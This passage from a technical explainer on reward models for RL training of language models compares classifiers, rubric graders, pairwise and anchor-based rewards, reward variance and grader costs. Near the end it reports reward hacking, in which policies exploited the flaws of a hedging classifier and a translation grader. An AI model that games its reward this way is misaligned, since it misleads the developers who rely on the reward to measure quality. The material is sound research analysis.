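| A | 9 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.34 |
| B | 9 | 0 | 1.8 | −0.27 |
| C | 9 | 0 | 1.7 | −1.07 |

The written scores now provide no signal, but the classifier's scores provide a strong one because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. The 0.3 gap between A and C now has almost the same effect as the 3.0 gap between A and D had in the group of four.

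Wang and colleagues prove in *RRC* that multiplying every score by the same positive number, or adding a constant, leaves the advantages unchanged. In the first basil example, the gaps between the expected scores of 8.00, 7.90 and 7.85 are half as wide as the classifier's, so these scores would give A, B and C exactly the same advantages as the classifier's scores. Under GRPO, exact ties in a group of good answers do harm, but thin margins do not as long as they are in proportion.

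The rescaling also magnifies mistakes. Three equally good answers with scores of 8.01, 8.00 and 7.99 get advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22. The classifier that misordered A, B and C, scoring them 1.1, 1.9 and 2.6, would give C an advantage of 1.20 and A one of −1.25, so training would favour C, the weakest answer. Random errors largely cancel out over many groups, but a consistent bias, such as scoring longer answers higher, doesn't. A grader that ties the three answers at least leaves the policy unchanged.

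As the policy improves, more groups contain only good answers. If 25% of its answers are bad, about 10% of groups of eight contain only good ones. That share rises to 66% when 5% of answers are bad, and to 92% when 1% are. The policy therefore learns less and less from a grader that gives all good answers the same score. This happened with Yang and colleagues' lone translation grader, whose rewards levelled off near the maximum.

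### Low variance and slow training

Razin and colleagues give the general theory behind this. They define reward variance as the variance in scores across the answers the policy would write to a prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two sampled answers. Unlike accuracy, it depends on the size of the gaps and on which answers the policy tends to write.

Their main theorem concerns how long training takes to raise the average reward on a prompt by a fixed amount. That time is at least proportional to

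(reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the variance is an average over the training prompts for the starting policy. If every gap shrinks tenfold, the variance falls by a factor of 100 and the minimum time grows 4.6 times. The same bound applies to true quality, so an accurate reward model with tiny gaps still trains slowly. Low variance makes the gradient small, and the proof establishes that the gradient cannot then grow quickly during training.

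The theorem assumes exact gradients and infinitely small training steps. A further result, which compares reward models, also assumes a policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer. Under these conditions, training with a reward model that orders every pair correctly can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that orders almost every pair wrongly can be fast if it scores one good answer far above everything else. This construction is extreme, and the researchers stress that accuracy is still desirable.

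They tested the theory by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with ordinary sampling. They used the classifier ArmoRM in place of true human preferences. The training algorithm, RLOO, compares each score with the scores of other answers to the same prompt but does not divide by the standard deviation. Four of the reward functions were as follows.

| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
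|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Classifier trained on pairs from an existing dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with its gaps reduced | 0.111 | 100% |

The version with reduced gaps ranked every answer correctly, but training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate classifiers did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), one classifier worked better than the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the classifiers and sometimes began to fall.

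After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated with reward variance at 0.83 and with accuracy at −0.40. An average of the two measures had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations seem to rest on only six reward models, and the negative one is partly by design, since the researchers built one of the six to be perfectly accurate but slow to train with.

Large gaps between reward scores don't help if they favor the wrong answers. In a second experiment, with publicly available reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and the lowest RewardBench score. Training with it produced the largest gains in its own reward, but not in the true reward.

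Razin and colleagues report that the implications of their theory also hold with GRPO. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which should still remove much of the slowdown caused by uniformly small gaps, though it can't help with exact ties. Training with a perfect classifier slows in the same way, but less. The variance of its scores is 1.52 over all four basil answers but only 0.016 over A, B and C.

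### Errors among the best answers

Training moves a policy towards the answers with the highest scores, so mistakes in scoring those answers ought to matter most. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse this in *Chasing the Tail* for the usual objective, which is average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. The best policy under that objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(score/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty.

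If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the trained policy takes 63% of its answers from the top tenth and less than 0.01% from the bottom tenth. Reversing the order of the answers within the top tenth then does about 8,000 times as much damage as reversing it within the bottom tenth.

The damage is still modest in absolute terms, since the win rate against the starting policy falls only from 90% to 89%. With a weaker penalty the loss grows, but it can't exceed 10 percentage points, because the answer with the highest score is still better than 90% of what the starting policy would write. The theory also measures quality by percentile, so it treats A and B as far apart if many answers fall between them, however similar they are. It assumes that the scores have the same continuous distribution as true quality, which rules out ties, so the result covers only answers ranked in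 the wrong order. It applies to classifiers as much as to generative graders.

Zhang and colleagues then try to improve a generative grader where it matters most, among the strongest answers. Their grader checks an answer against a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 3. The score is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets, so two strong answers can easily meet the same criteria and tie. To separate such answers, the program scores a pool of answers, takes the top two and asks GPT-4.1 what distinguishes them. GPT-4.1 then adds or sharpens criteria, and the program scores the pool again.

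In one medical example, two strong answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied under the original rubric. The new criterion was whether the answer says urgent imaging is required to confirm the diagnosis, and only one did. The criterion breaks the tie with a reason, which a finer scale or a random decimal can't do.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on rubrics at several stages of refinement. "Great" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, "good" ones from a smaller Gemini model, and the diverse set from a wider range of strong models. The first two result columns are for health questions. The last two show the rubrics' agreement with GPT-4.1 on pairs of answers from a stronger and a weaker model.

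| Rubric | Win rate against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench score | Accuracy, stronger answers | Accuracy, weaker answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined on one good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Refined on one great pair | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined on four great pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Refined on four great and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% | 69.8% |

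The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because the researchers counted ties as wrong and didn't publish the tie rate. Extra criteria would break some ties, which would raise accuracy even if they broke them at random. The training results are better evidence. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, which could inflate the win rates, but scores also rose on HealthBench, where medical experts wrote the criteria. In longer runs, policies trained on the unrefined rubrics peaked early and then got worse, while those trained on the most refined rubrics held their gains for much longer.

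### Rewards built from comparisons

If a generative model is better at comparing answers than at scoring them, a developer could calculate the reward from its comparisons alone, as Wang and colleagues propose in *RRC*. They first trained a classifier and a generative model from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the same 40,500 preference labels. The generative model was clearly better than the classifier at ranking answers on RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

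Most of that lead disappeared in policy training. On AlpacaEval2, the policy won 31.4% of comparisons against a GPT-4 model's answers when the reward was a verdict-token probability, and 30.5% when the reward came from the classifier. AlpacaEval2 has 805 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points and the two are effectively equal. The generative model also learned from the annotators' written reasons, which the classifier did not. That extra data may explain part of its lead in ranking, but it makes the small gain in training more striking.

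Wang and colleagues build rewards in two ways. In self-competitive ranking, the grader compares every pair of answers in the group, and each answer earns 0.1 for every other answer it beats. In anchor-guided ranking, the grader compares each answer with a fixed set of anchor answers that a reference policy wrote in advance, and the answer earns 0.1 for every anchor it beats. In either version, the grader can repeat each comparison eight times and take the majority verdict.

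The results below are for 8-billion-parameter graders and a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct policy that reasons before it answers. The policy scored 27.4% before this stage of training.

| Reward | AlpacaEval2 | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 33.2% | 8.2 hours |
| Verdict probability | 35.8% | 10.5 hours |
| All pairs | 38.7% | 13.2 hours |
| Anchors | 39.4% | 10.6 hours |
| All pairs, eight votes | 40.0% | 15.2 hours |
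| Anchors, eight votes | 41.3% | 11.8 hours |

Replacing the verdict probability with anchors accounts for 3.6 points of the headline gain from 35.8% to 41.3%, and voting accounts for the other 1.9.

More computation alone doesn't explain the gain. With the 3-billion-parameter grader, Wang and colleagues gave the older method as many calls as the new ones. It reached 32.8% with majority voting and 30.1% with averaged probabilities, compared with 36.4% for all pairs and 35.8% for anchors. But the older method compares each answer with a single reference, while the new ones use several opponents. A comparison that averages verdict probabilities over eight anchors is missing, and would separate the benefit of more opponents from that of discarding the probabilities.

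### Whether win counts measure the size of a difference

If the grader orders the basil answers correctly every time, they win 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons, however large or small the gaps in quality between them. The win counts then don't reflect the size of those gaps, although Wang and colleagues claim that they do because a much better answer beats more opponents.

| Answer | Advantage from true utilities | Wins | Advantage from wins |
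|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.71 | 3 | 1.34 |
| B | 0.55 | 2 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.47 | 1 | −0.45 |
| D | −1.73 | 0 | −1.34 |

The gap between A and B is now as large as the gap between C and D, although the true gaps are 0.2 and 2.7. Training would even discourage C, which is a good answer.

Win counts can measure margins if the grader's verdicts vary as much as people's do. If it prefers A to B 55% of the time, A to D 95% of the time, and so on, the four answers win 2.08, 1.92, 1.84 and 0.17 comparisons on average. These averages give advantages of 0.75, 0.54, 0.44 and −1.72, which are very close to the ideal ones. Majority voting removes this variation and pushes the counts back towards 3, 2, 1 and 0. Voting still improved 56 of the 60 published results, so a reliable order seems to have helped more than accurate margins.

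The printed algorithm for all pairs sorts the answers into a single order before it assigns rewards, so a group of eight always gets evenly spaced rewards of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.7. Eight equally good answers would get the same spread, so the algorithm builds the oversensitivity that classifiers show by accident into the reward.

Counting wins against anchors can reflect the margin between two answers only if some anchors fall between them in quality. If all eight anchors are about as bad as D, then A, B and C beat all of them and tie at 0.8. *RRC* takes its anchors from a fixed policy, which Wang and colleagues argue keeps the target stable. But if the policy being trained improves enough, its answers will beat every anchor and the ties will return.

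### Reusing earlier answers as a scale

*RankBuffer* (2026) describes a set of anchors that grows with the policy. For each prompt, the program keeps earlier answers as anchors, ordered from worst to best. The judge reads a new answer with these anchors and returns its place in the order. If several new answers fall between the same two anchors, the judge ranks them against each other. Answers that fall above or below the whole list can extend it, and an answer from the middle of a crowded gap can become a new anchor. The program drops inner anchors that go unused.

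The experiments used a Qwen3-30B judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy on 1,000 prompts, with eight answers per group and four initial anchors per prompt. The method averaged 57.3 on four open-ended benchmarks, compared with 53.4 for the best method that scored answers separately. It nearly matched the all-pairs version of *RRC* while using less than half as many judge tokens.

In one ablation, the judge placed answers in gaps but did not rank those that shared a gap, so they received equal rewards. This used 16.5% fewer tokens, but the average fell to 54.3. Distinguishing close answers therefore seems to be worth about three points here, which is the most direct evidence that breaking ties well improves training. Random tie-breaking was not tested, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from ranking close answers correctly and how much from simply giving them different rewards.

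Two things also make the result less certain. The Qwen model that judged the answers in training also judged all four benchmarks, so a policy that learned that model's particular biases would score well. Starting with two, four or seven anchors gave averages of 56.1, 57.3 and 56.4. The lack of a clear trend suggests that scores vary by about a point between runs.

In another test, the judge received only the anchors' labels, not their text, and the AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 82.8% to 51.9%. The judge was in effect placing each answer on a short scale whose steps had no stated meaning.

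### Reasoning only about uncertain pairs

A developer can also combine the speed of a one-step judgement with written reasoning. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, train a single Qwen3 model to do both. In fast mode, the model reads two answers and gives its verdict in one token, "A" or "B". In slow mode, it writes out its reasoning before the verdict. They describe the fast mode as scalar, but it compares two answers rather than scoring each one as a classifier would.

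The researchers first train the fast verdict on preference pairs, with a penalty for giving probability to any token other than "A" and "B". They then use GRPO to train the slow mode, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for an invalid format.

The model always runs the fast mode first. Its result counts as uncertain if the difference between the probabilities of "A" and "B" is below one threshold and the probability on unrelated tokens is above another. In that case, the program appends the word "tie" to the prompt, which triggers the slow mode.

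| Mode of the 8-billion-parameter model | Average accuracy on three benchmarks | Average time per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Fast only | 77.6% | 0.12 seconds |
| Slow only | 84.2% | 26.1 seconds |
| Combined | 84.3% | 19.1 seconds |

The combined model matches the slow one and uses 22.5% fewer tokens. It stops after the fast verdict on 39% of pairs. On JudgeBench, reasoning corrected the fast verdict on 26% of pairs but turned a correct verdict into a wrong one on 18%.

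The saving may be smallest where graders most need to tell good answers apart. If the fast mode gives A a probability of 55%, that can mean the model can't determine which answer is right, and reasoning justifies the extra time. It can also mean that the answers are nearly equal and 55% is already correct. The slow mode would then take many seconds to change it to a probability near 0% or 100%. Wu and colleagues tested accuracy on pairs with a definite winner and did not train a policy with the model, so the effect on near-equal answers is unknown.

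They also compare their model with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an ordinary classifier built on Qwen3, which averaged 83.2% without writing any reasoning. The classifier learned from about 20 million preference pairs, while their model learned from 20,000. Reasoning seems to have made up for a great deal of missing data, but it makes the grader much slower.

### What each design costs

The table shows how many calls are needed to score a group of eight answers once. The figure for the ordered list comes from the 36,900 judge calls that *RankBuffer* reports for about 4,000 groups.

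| Design | Grader calls | Ties | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 8 | Almost none | No |
| Written score for each answer | 8 | Common | No |
| Verdict probability against one reference, both orders | 16 | Rare | No |
| All pairs, one order | 28 | Only from cycles | Yes |
| Eight anchors, one order | 64 | Common once the policy beats every anchor | No |
| Ordered list of earlier answers | About 9 | None | No |

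The number of calls is only a rough measure of compute. A classifier call processes the text once, while a grader that reasons may generate hundreds of tokens, and a judge given a list of anchors must process a much longer input. The ordered list used about 2,400 tokens per call.

Training time also depends on engineering. Wang and colleagues ran eight copies of the grader in parallel and overlapped grading with the policy's training, so eight times as many comparisons added only one to two hours. By their own formula, the anchors they present as a way to save calls do so only when there are three or fewer for a group of eight. With eight anchors, the method makes more than twice as many comparisons as all pairs, yet it took 2.6 hours less. They don't explain why, and preparing the anchors in advance isn't the reason, because the all-pairs method has none to prepare.

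Cycles cause a smaller problem, because they can leave answers A, B and C tied with one win each. Wang and colleagues look for the order that contradicts the fewest votes. If A beats B by 7 votes to 1, B beats C by 6 to 2 and C beats A by 5 to 3, they discard the last result and rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst. Leaving this step out lowered AlpacaEval2 scores by 0.6 points with the smaller grader and 1.9 with the larger one.

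When a grader writes out its reasoning, a developer can read why one answer won, and a rubric shows which criteria an answer failed. A classifier gives no reason, and neither does the *RankBuffer* judge, which saves tokens by returning only a position or an order.

Prompted graders are also the easiest to adapt. A developer who decides that basil answers should mention drainage only has to add one line to the rubric, whereas changing a classifier takes new preference pairs and more training. Zhang and colleagues found that adding 5,000 answers from other models to the training data did not help their Bradley-Terry classifier guide the policy, though they note that others have succeeded with far larger datasets.

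Every design is vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a policy exploits a grader's mistakes. Policies did this with both Viswanathan and colleagues' hedging classifier and the lone translation grader. Comparing answers within a group doesn't prevent it, because if all eight answers share a flaw, the ranking doesn't penalize it, and the best answer still gets an advantage of about 1.5.
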